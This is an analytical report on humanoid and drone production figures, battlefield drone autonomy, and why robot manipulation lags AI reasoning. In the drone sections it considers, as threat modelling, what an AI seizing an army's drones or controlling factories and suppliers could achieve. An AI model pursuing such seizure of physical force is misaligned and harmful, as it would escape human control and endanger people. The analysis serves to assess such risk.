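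The share going to workplaces seems to be rising. Counterpoint's figure of 18% for factories and warehouses comes to about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in half a year, 75 times as many, and put most of them to use immediately. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect mass adoption of humanoids as general helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

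Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. In September 2026 IDC raised its forecast for 2030 from about 510,000 shipments to more than 750,000, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Interact Analysis doesn't expect the commercial turning point until after 2032, and forecasts just over 700,000 shipments for real-world applications in 2035. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because even if 750,000 humanoids ship in 2030, most could still be used for shows, teaching and companionship.

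Even robots with no useful job are somewhat relevant to the physical power of AI. To make them, companies have had to find suppliers of motors and gearboxes, train workers and learn to repair machines in large numbers. Those suppliers, workers and skills would help if demand for working humanoids suddenly rose. Better software would help less with many of the robots already sold, since a half-size robot built to dance lacks the reach and strength for most factory jobs.

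## How many drones are produced, and how many can fly without a pilot?

Drone makers build over a million machines a month, far more than humanoid makers do, and most military drones are destroyed in use. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16 million drones of all kinds were produced in 2025, but this may be too low. They put production of first-person-view (FPV) drones at just over 2 million a year, while Ukrainian officials' statements imply about 7 million for 2025, with 3 million built in Ukraine and 4 million in Russia. If the 16 million includes only 2 million FPV drones, using the higher FPV figure would raise the total to about 21 million.

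### Production by country

Ukraine built a few hundred drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024, and expects to build about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. At that rate, annual production would double about every 13 months between 2024 and 2026. Most of these are FPV drones. *Pentagon Admits US Drone Production Remains Far Behind Ukraine* (Zakharchenko, 2026) puts expected FPV production for 2026 at 6 to 7 million.

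Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave a higher number in June 2026, when he announced that the country would make 10 million drones by the end of the year, according to bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). By mid-July he was describing 10 million a year as current production and 20 million as the target with foreign support, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year* (2026). Both 7 and 10 million could be right if production was rising fast and Zelensky was multiplying the latest month's output by 12. I think 7 million is the better estimate for the calendar year.

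Russia doesn't disclose detailed figures for military production (The Moscow Times, 2026), so most estimates come from Ukraine. In April Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned more than 7 million FPV drones for 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). In May Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the figure at 7.3 million, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). Russian deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said in a June interview that companies could supply over 15,000 a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023, TASS reported. That rate would produce about 5.5 million a year.

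Russia may be producing fewer drones than planned. Syrskyi claimed a 1.5-to-1 advantage in FPV drones in June, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, estimated in April that Ukraine used 30% more drones than Russia. If each army uses drones in proportion to its country's production, Ukraine's production of 6.5 million implies 4.3 to 5 million for Russia. But the Russian defence ministry says that drone deliveries to its troops more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to AiF's *Минобороны РФ увеличило поставки БПЛА в войска более чем в два раза* (2026), which fits the 7.3 million better.

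The Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027 under the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, according to Zakharchenko. Ukraine builds that many FPV drones in about 11 days.

China's drone production is the largest gap in the data. There seems to be no reliable public count of it, civilian or military. China probably made most of the non-military drones in the world total, because Chinese companies such as DJI dominate the market for camera drones.

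| Country | FPV drones in 2025 | FPV drones in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3 million | 6 to 7 million | expected production |
| Russia | about 4 million | 4 to 7 million | a reported plan, claimed capacity and ratios of use |
| United States | no figure | fewer than 200,000 by February 2027 | planned orders |
| China | no figure | no figure | none |

Long-range drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and cost far more, are much rarer. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russian production rose from 15,000 in 2024 to over 30,000 (Institute for the Study of War, *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, 2025). Ukrainian military intelligence puts Russia's order for 2026 at more than 100,000 (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026).

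### Capacity, contracts, deliveries and use

Many claims about drone numbers confuse factory capacity, orders, deliveries and launches. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, puts Ukraine's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, at least a million more than the country expects to build in 2026. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) refers to 2.5-fold growth in drone output in 2025, but the minister cited in the article was talking about deliveries to the armed forces.

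A similar mistake appeared in October 2026 in the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The article reported that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency, not production, had increased by almost 3.7 times, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%, not 370%. *Міноборони* (h.ua, 2026), which covers the same announcement in more detail, specifies that the ratio is for FPV drones only.

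It's also unclear which period the ministry used for comparison. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reports 3 Million FPV Drones Supplied to Its Armed Forces* (2025). Multiplying this by 3.7 gives almost 9 million by early October, which is more than Ukraine expects to build in the whole year. The agency's FPV contracts for 2026 were only 54% above the total for 2025. The ministry probably compared part of 2026 with the same part of 2025, when deliveries were still low. Deliveries have clearly grown a lot, but the ratio can't be used to calculate a yearly total.

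Russian figures for drone production and use also get confused. www1.ru's *Russia increases FPV drone production to millions of units per year* (2026) says the Russian army uses an average of about 830 FPV drones an hour. That is almost certainly the production plan converted to an hourly rate, since the planned 7.3 million drones divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is 833.

Zelensky said in August that Ukraine was averaging 300 long-range drones a day and aimed for 1,000. These figures are described as launches in the headline of Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), but as production in the article itself. Either reading is plausible, since the French analyst Clément Molin had counted 237 launches a day in April.

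### Why workshops could build millions

An FPV drone has four small motors on a light frame, with a battery, a camera, a control board and a radio or cable link. Each propeller sits directly on its motor, so the drone doesn't need reducers, the precision gearboxes in a humanoid's joints. Hobbyists were already racing such drones before the war, so cheap parts were on sale in large numbers. People can assemble the drones at a bench with hand tools. The motors don't need to last for years, because a drone used as a weapon flies only once.

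Newstimes' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026) describes how Russian production grew from hundreds of drones built in basements and garages to tens of thousands built under state contracts. Drone production was also easier to staff than other arms production during a labour shortage. In Ukraine, more than 160 companies make FPV drones. If they split 6.5 million drones a year equally, each would make about 110 a day, which a fairly large workshop could manage.

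Prices are also low. *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Ukrainian combat units had received 485,000 drones and other items through an online marketplace where they choose their own equipment. These were worth UAH 31.4 billion, or about $1,550 per item on average. The marketplace offers nearly 800 items from over 200 manufacturers, and those in stock arrive in nine days on average. A small company can therefore sell a new design and hear from its users quickly.

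The large number of small companies has since become a problem. Industry officials and analysts told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that Ukrainian arms production might stall. Meduza's summary mentions a lack of capital and skilled workers, many of whom have gone abroad or to the front. Russian strikes also make property owners reluctant to rent out space for production. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026) adds that more than 1,300 defence companies share the funding, which holds back the most promising ones. Some companies now build drones in Britain, Germany or the United States instead.

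So far, money seems to limit Ukraine's drone production more than manufacturing capacity does, because in January the country had more capacity than it expected to use all year. The government doubled the value of its drone contracts to UAH 333.6 billion (about $8 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). But €15.4 billion of the European Union defence support available to Ukraine for 2026 was still unused in October, according to Powers, so slow spending may matter as much as a shortage of funds. Company heads seeking investors also have a reason to emphasise the lack of money.

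### Parts from China

Drone assembly is spread across hundreds of sites, but many of the parts come from China. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service told Politico in June 2025 that Chinese manufacturers supplied Russia's drone developers with engines, navigation and optical systems, microcircuits, processor modules and control boards. It described the dependence as critical, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The suppliers reportedly avoid export controls by changing company names and using shell companies. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company also sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw materials for carbon fibre early in 2026.

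Ukraine's dependence is harder to measure. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026) gives the share that Ukrainian companies build, but that share is little guide to where the parts come from. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says the industry has localised component production, but doesn't give a percentage. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and the great majority of its rare-earth magnets. Small electric motors need these magnets, so even motors made in Ukraine probably contain Chinese ones.

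This supply chain affects who could stop an army of drones. Bombing one workshop, or attacking its computers, would hardly change total production. A Chinese ban on exports of magnets, cells and control boards could reduce production far more once stocks of parts ran out. An AI that relied on drones would also be vulnerable to such a ban unless it controlled factories in China. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to limit production at much higher volumes.

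### Stock and production for a weapon used once

Armies use up FPV drones so quickly that the stock is only a small fraction of annual production. Suppose that an army starts with none and receives 500,000 a month. Each month it uses or loses 80% of all the drones it has had on hand, including the new ones. The stock at the end of each month is then

*S*ₜ = 0.2 × (*S*ₜ₋₁ + 500,000)

This gives a stock of 100,000 drones after one month, 120,000 after two and 124,000 after three, levelling off at 125,000. By the end of a year the factories have built 6 million drones, and the army still has about 2% of them. If production doubles, the stock reaches 225,000 a month later and soon approaches 250,000. If production stops instead, the stock falls to 25,000 after one month and 5,000 after two.

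The 80% is only an illustration, but the stock of a weapon that is used up quickly always follows recent production closely. An AI that seized every FPV drone in such an army could fight for only about a week at the usual pace. To fight longer, it would need to control the workshops, their suppliers and the roads between them.

Long-range drones are easier to stockpile. Russia had about 10,000 piston-engined attack drones in store in October 2026 and was building 2,000 jet-powered ones a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. Harasym and colleagues counted 2,500 Russian launches, including decoys, in one week in May. At that pace, the stockpile would last about four weeks.

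Drones in storage can also become less useful when the other side changes its equipment. After Russia began launching more jet-powered drones in June, Ukraine shot down a smaller share of attacking drones, and its manufacturers had to develop new interceptors. A large stock of last year's model could be much less useful than its size suggests.

### What the software does

Most attack drones still have a pilot. Radio jamming can break the pilot's link to the drone, which then usually crashes. Some drones are instead connected to the pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind them for many kilometres and can't be jammed. StrategyPage estimates that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones use such a cable.

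Another remedy is software that tracks the target and steers the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot still has to find and choose the target, fly the drone towards it and lock the software onto it. Breaking Defense (2025) describes this as a huge improvement over a drone that needs a pilot all the way to impact, though still very limited.

A drone that navigates by itself can cover a longer route without a pilot or satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. Some systems can also detect and attack a target. Drones that coordinate in a group, often called a swarm, would share information and divide up targets, so one person could supervise many of them.

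The best count of how common these abilities are is from 2024, when Ukraine contracted nearly 2 million drones. Only 10,000 of them, about 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance, according to a study by Kateryna Bondar that Breaking Defense covered. The study, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that systems with AI typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

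That share is now badly out of date. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that short-range FPV drones began to get last-stretch guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles followed in 2026. Axe doesn't give a percentage. Fibre-optic drones have little need for such guidance because their link can't be jammed. If StrategyPage is right about fibre-optic drones, the share of Ukrainian drones with last-stretch guidance is probably below two thirds. The true figure could be anywhere from a few percent to around half.

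Drones that can do more on their own are much less common. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, which have a range of over 200 km, in three months of 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). At that pace it would use 40,000 a year, or about 0.6% of its drone production. The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but it isn't clear how often crews let the software choose the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Ukrainian developers described the current state as "task-level autonomy", meaning separate functions such as tracking and assisted navigation. One said that both sides had fuller autonomy but weren't using it widely.

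Coordinated groups of drones seem to be at an earlier stage. According to Powers, Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. But there is no good evidence that swarms make up a measurable share of either army's drones.

### People in drone units

Reliable figures for the size of drone crews are hard to find, so this estimate is rough. Ukraine builds about 18,000 FPV drones a day. If each crew of four launched six a day, using them all would take 3,000 crews, or 12,000 people. Reserves, drivers, repair staff and the workers who build the drones would add to this total.

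Last-stretch guidance removes few of these jobs. Someone still has to charge the batteries, attach the explosives, carry the drones to a launch site and find targets. But the software can make each drone more effective. Austin Vernon's *Fighting for Survival* says the best units and drones perform nearly ten times as well as the worst, and that performance depends partly on the operator's skill. If software brought weak crews closer to the strongest, the same number of drones could do several times as much damage.

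The share of drones that hit a target could rise a lot. Ukrainian forces struck more than 160,000 targets in April 2026, according to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*. At 7 million drones a year, Ukraine builds about 580,000 a month, or between three and four for each target struck. Other weapons probably hit some of those targets, which would make the number of drones built per drone hit higher.

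If one person could supervise ten drones in the air, an army would need far fewer pilots but almost as many ground crew. An AI could in principle replace all the pilots, but it would still need machines that can handle batteries and explosives, or people willing to do so.

### Ground robots

Military ground robots are mostly small tracked or wheeled vehicles that a person drives by remote control. Ukraine contracted more than 22,000 of them between January and July 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025 (Bodnar, 2026, *The Ministry of Defence has procured more than 22,000 ground-based drones*). Most are for carrying supplies, and the rest are for engineering work and combat. The order is larger than world production of humanoid robots in 2025.

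These counts are hard to compare, as are those for drones. The ministry's 2025 contracts must have covered a little over 11,000 ground robots, but Particle.news reports that nearly 15,000 were fielded that year, three times as many as in 2024. Donations, purchases by individual units and older contracts might explain the difference. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) gives 1,028 ground robots received by mid-2026, but that figure covers only the marketplace and related ordering systems. Russia hasn't published a comparable total.

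Ground robots already do dangerous physical work, such as bringing ammunition to the front and taking wounded soldiers back. They don't need hands for this because soldiers load and unload them.

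## Why is handling objects harder for machines than reasoning?

Almost any soldier can load a crate onto a ground robot, but it's hard to build a machine that can load whatever crate turns up. Intellectual tasks that people find hard have often been easier to automate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard or even impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving around. Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox.

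By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Marvin Minsky, who had worked on a block-stacking robot at MIT with Seymour Papert, found that they had to program even the rule against taking a block out of the tower the robot was building. People follow that rule without noticing it. Minsky concluded in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", so our sense of which tasks are simple is unreliable. Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, blamed the researchers' idea of intelligence, which included chess and calculus but not walking across a room.

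By late 2026 the gap between machines' reasoning and their handling of objects was very wide. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But trained robots still failed at simple assembly. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) had anticipated a similar gap, suggesting that computers might soon automate most work with information while people still did construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

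### Is there really a paradox?

Some researchers doubt that the pattern is real. Newell (1983) called it a myth in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, five years before *Mind Children* was published. The most detailed criticism is *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the pattern by taking a sample of tasks and comparing how hard each one is for people and for machines.

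The result of such a test would depend heavily on which tasks it included. Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and machines. Predicting hit songs is hard for both. Researchers find neither kind of task very interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan argues that the apparent opposition between human and machine abilities comes from this selection.

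That is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in handling objects, because loading, cleaning and repair matter whether or not they are a fair sample of all tasks. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines outside narrow fields with fixed rules, and suspects that superhuman reasoning is a myth. The Riemann proof makes that harder to believe, though mathematics has the advantage over law and medicine that a program can check the answer.

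### Evolution

Moravec argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make the brain very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought people are bad at it in absolute terms, but had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

The rough dates below show that machines haven't consistently mastered the youngest skills first. They should have if a skill's age were the main factor in how hard it is for machines.

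| Skill | Approximate age | When machines matched skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long numbers | a few thousand years | 1950s |
| Chess | about 1,500 years | 1990s |
| Outlining objects in photographs | over 500 million years (vision) | 2010s |
| Fluent writing | a few thousand years (speech is far older) | early 2020s |
| Research mathematics | a few thousand years | 2026 |
| Handling varied objects | tens of millions of years (grasping hands) | not yet |

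Vision fits the paradox poorly. It evolved before grasping hands, and people cited it as a prime example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. A list of six hand-picked skills is open to Narayanan's objection about selection, but it is enough to show that machines can acquire older skills before newer ones.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, tries to correct the explanation. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Good hand-eye coordination helps an animal even if no others have it, whereas communicating well is of little use if no other member of the species can do it.

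Erdil also argues that the human genome is too small to specify hand skills in detail. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is more than 100,000 times too small to hold the settings of an adult brain. Children must therefore inherit a body, some instincts and a very good way of learning, and learn the rest.

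Learning to handle objects doesn't seem to require a prohibitive amount of computing. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the brain of Moravec's one-year-old has performed at most 3 × 10^23 operations, fewer than companies use to train a single leading language model. If this is right, robots need a better way of learning, or better material to learn from.

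Erdil thinks people misjudge difficulty because nearly everyone is good at the skills that evolution has refined most. Mathematicians differ enormously in ability, which makes mathematics look hard. His rule of thumb is that AI will automate a task sooner if the best people far outperform the average person with equal training. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate mathematics, research and software before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He has been right so far, but AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and programming by then, so the forecast was not a very demanding test of his rule.

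### The data shortage

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and hardly any of it explains how to move a hand. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains policies for robots, argues in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that people don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company attributes the whole paradox to a shortage of data.

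Physical Intelligence supported this with an experiment. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson had published 15 household tasks for robots, such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and spreading peanut butter. The company took a model already trained on many other robot tasks and trained it further on each new one, usually with less than nine hours of data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company also gave this extra training to a model for images and text that had no earlier robot training. That model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way through.

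The comparison is good evidence that experience with physical tasks carries over to new ones. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it didn't choose the tasks.

A crude calculation gives some idea of what it would cost to end the shortage of robot training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which would take a person around 750 million hours to read. Recording people operating robots for that many hours would cost about $22 billion at $30 an hour, excluding the robots. It would also take 375,000 robots working 2,000 hours each, more than six times the number of humanoids ever built. However, cheap robot arms would be enough for much of the work, and robots may need far less data than this, since an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. The largest technology companies could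 afford the $22 billion, but it is far more than a university could spend.

Data from one setting may also have limited use in another. Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026) that a robot's skill might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards more general skill takes about ten times as much data. Three such steps would increase the data needed for one task from nine hours to 9,000, or more than four years of work for one operator. The company hopes that experience from many tasks will reduce the data needed for each new one.

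### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Figure and Tesla hope to avoid much of this cost by training robots on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this approach will fail because video doesn't record touch.

His argument starts with the successes of machine learning. Systems that transcribe speech, label images and write text learned from huge collections of data, but engineers had first worked out how to record that data in a form that preserves what matters. Telephone companies, for example, spent much of the twentieth century finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, so there is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play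 it back.

Brooks gives evidence that touch matters. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of four kinds, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the faint vibration when an object begins to slip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second film, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

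In the films, the woman was much slower without feeling in her fingertips, but she still lit the match. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which most robots can't do. But she had learned to use her hands with feeling in her fingertips and had no time to adapt to losing it. A robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals.

Physical Intelligence's results three months later suggest that it can. Robots with simple grippers and no force sensors completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks. Brooks, who works with Holson at Robust.AI, had cited those tasks as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but he now says he "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision. A wrist camera can show the rubber fingers bending or the bread flattening under the knife,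 and the policy can infer from this how hard the robot is pressing.

The results don't settle the argument. Physical Intelligence trained its policies on recordings of people steering the robot, which included the robot's own movements. Figure and Tesla are betting on video of human hands, which contains less information. Brooks had also warned that robots in impressive films usually can't do much beyond the task shown, and a 52% success rate after training for each task is far below human skill. His claim that vision can't be enough for fine work now looks too strong, but his doubts about general human-like dexterity have held up better. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson has since set harder tasks, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through a door and taking out the rubbish.

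### Slow practice

A reasoning system can practise on thousands of computers at once, and in mathematics a program can check each attempt almost immediately. A robot has to wait for objects to move. If each attempt takes one minute, including putting everything back, a robot working day and night needs nearly two years for a million attempts. It also wears out its motors and breaks some of the objects.

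As a remedy, Moravec proposed in 1991 that a robot could rehearse a task many times in simulation and learn from its simulated mistakes before touching anything. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that robots can do backflips, but many struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. This may be partly because simulation works well for only some kinds of movement. A backflip depends mostly on the robot's own body and a flat floor, which are fairly easy to simulate. Cloth, peanut butter and the friction between a wet glass and a rubber finger are much harder to simulate.

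The contrast also suggests that age doesn't explain everything, since legs are older than hands. Slow practice is a better explanation, but it doesn't mean that machines will always be at a disadvantage. Each person has to learn to tie a knot separately, but engineers can copy a policy that works on one robot to every robot of the same model in minutes.

### Hands and skin

Brooks notes that most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions of this gripper. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none combines the strength, toughness and lifespan that factories need. Holson says that touch sensors are still expensive, delicate and far less advanced than cameras.

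Teleoperation can show whether a robot is limited by its hand or its policy. If a person can do a task by steering the robot, its hardware must be good enough for that task. People demonstrated Holson's tasks on Physical Intelligence's robots, so the failed attempts after training were mostly due to the policy. But better software wouldn't have helped with two of the five hardest tasks, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool.

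Hardware is therefore a limit, though simple grippers can do more than most control policies achieve with them. Testing a robot by having a person steer it shows what is physically possible, but not whether the robot could do the job at a useful speed, because it can still be slow and clumsy under human control.

### Reliability

Part of the gap arises because people can judge reasoning by its best attempt. A mathematician can discard many failed proofs and publish the one that works. If a system succeeds on 52% of attempts and its failures are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a proof checker can identify the correct proof. A robot can also try again with a sock, but not with a glass it has dropped and broken.

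A small failure rate per step can make a robot useless without a person nearby, as with the 100-step job described earlier. Holson considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacles and compares robots with driverless cars. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

High standards help explain why good demonstrations take so long to become products, but not why the demonstrations were so poor for decades. The robots of the 1970s that took hours to pick up blocks would have failed by any standard.

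### How long might the lag last?

Moravec expected faster computers to close most of the gap. In 1991 he predicted that between 2000 and 2010 robots would be able to clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients, using computers that performed a billion operations per second. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s. The hardware forecast was roughly right, since a single AI chip now exceeds his estimate for the brain, but robots still can't clean an ordinary bathroom reliably. Faster chips alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap.

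If evolution mainly contributed a better way of learning, the lag could end quite suddenly. Finding a better learning algorithm is intellectual work, at which AI is improving fast, and a new algorithm could improve existing robots. Nobody can reliably predict when such a discovery might come. Narayanan makes a similar point about vision: most of the ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough existed before Moravec published his book, but he couldn't have known how important they would become. A breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, so Narayanan regards the paradox as false comfort, although he expects adoption to be slow even then.

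If the main obstacle is a shortage of data, progress is likely to be steadier over several years, as companies pay for more recordings and robots in use produce their own. If Brooks is right about touch, progress will take longer, because engineers would first need to invent good sensors and then collect years of recordings. He expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable, and calls the idea that they will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Holson, who used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, now says at least six, which would mean 2032 at the earliest.

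The evidence for a data shortage is stronger than the evidence that robots need touch, so Holson's shorter estimate seems more plausible than Brooks's. The lag will probably end at different times for different kinds of physical work. Sorting laundry needs only a gripper and a camera, and dropping a sock does no harm. Plumbing is harder because a plumber has to reach behind a sink and judge by feel whether a joint is tight, and a mistake can flood the kitchen.

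## What can robot hands do in 2026?

A well-trained robot in 2026 can often pick up a familiar object and put it somewhere else. It usually fails when it has to use a tool or fit two parts together, and its success rate can fall sharply if the lighting, the table or the objects change. People teleoperating the same robots do far better, so most of the weakness is in the robots' control policy. Most of the tests behind these conclusions ran in simulation, though two of the most useful used physical robots.

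### How a policy turns images into movements

A typical policy receives images from a camera overlooking the scene and one on each wrist, the robot's current joint positions, and a written instruction such as "put the ball in the bowl". A neural network, often first trained on images and text, computes a short sequence of target positions for the arms and fingers. Motor controllers carry out the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

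*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared trained policies that carry out 16 or 30 movements per cycle, at 30 movements a second. The robot therefore acts for about half a second or one second before it uses new images. If a cup starts to slip early in that time, the policy can't respond until the next cycle.

Most policies learn by imitation. Developers record people doing a task, then adjust the network until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous Point Policy*, measure the mismatch as an average error over the next *H* = 16 time steps and *K* = 6 points on the hand (the wrist and five fingertips):

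*L* = (1 / *HK*) Σₕ Σₖ | *p̂*ₕₖ − *p*ₕₖ |

Here *p*ₕₖ is the recorded position of point *k* at step *h*, and *p̂*ₕₖ is the predicted one. Predictions score better the more closely they copy the demonstrator's hand, whether or not the ball ends up in the bowl. A small error can also move the robot into a position that isn't in the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Many recordings come from teleoperation. Luo and colleagues had operators steer simulated hands using gloves and wrist trackers, producing 18,000 demonstrations totaling 56 hours. They trained π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, on different numbers of demonstrations. The model put a ball in a bowl in 7% of trials after training on 10 demonstrations and in 83% after training on about 440. The same increase raised its success at cutting with scissors from 1% to 44%.

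Human video is easier to collect because recording it doesn't require a robot. Kim and colleagues first trained a network on about a million clips of people using their hands, 240 hours in total, and then on 100 bare-handed demonstrations of each task or object. One person can record about 200 demonstrations in an hour. A vision-language model lists the objects named in the robot's instruction, a second program finds their pixels in the camera image, and a stereo camera gives their positions in three dimensions. The network then predicts where the wrist and fingertips should go, and a solver converts those positions into joint angles. Since positions alone don't specify how hard to press, the network also predicts which fingertips should be touching the object, and the controller closes those fingers slightly further.

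A robot can also learn from its own practice. In one method, which Physical Intelligence described in November 2025, a second network learns to estimate how close an attempt is to success, and further training favours the movements that raised the estimate. People step in to correct some of the mistakes, and those corrections also become training data. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

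### What people can do with the same robots

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test for separating the effect of the policy from that of the hardware. Its 18 physical tasks include stacking bowls, inserting a charger and packing a backpack. Six tasks were assigned to each of three types of two-armed robot with simple two-finger grippers. The researchers trained ten policies on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, then gave each policy 180 trials, 10 per task. Three evaluators scored every trial without knowing which policy was in control.

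The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Expert teleoperators using the same robots succeeded in 100%.

The teleoperators show that the robots' arms and grippers are good enough for all 18 tasks, so the entire 87-percentage-point gap is due to control. More generally, if people operating a robot succeed in a share *T* of trials and a policy succeeds in a share *P*, the hardware accounts for failures in at most 1 − *T* of trials, and control for failures in at least *T* − *P*. The hardware's share may be lower than 1 − *T* because people can also fail due to an awkward steering device or a poor view.

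The human score of 100% on these 18 tasks doesn't mean that a two-finger gripper could do most physical work, because the researchers chose tasks that these robots could do. Each operator also had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data.

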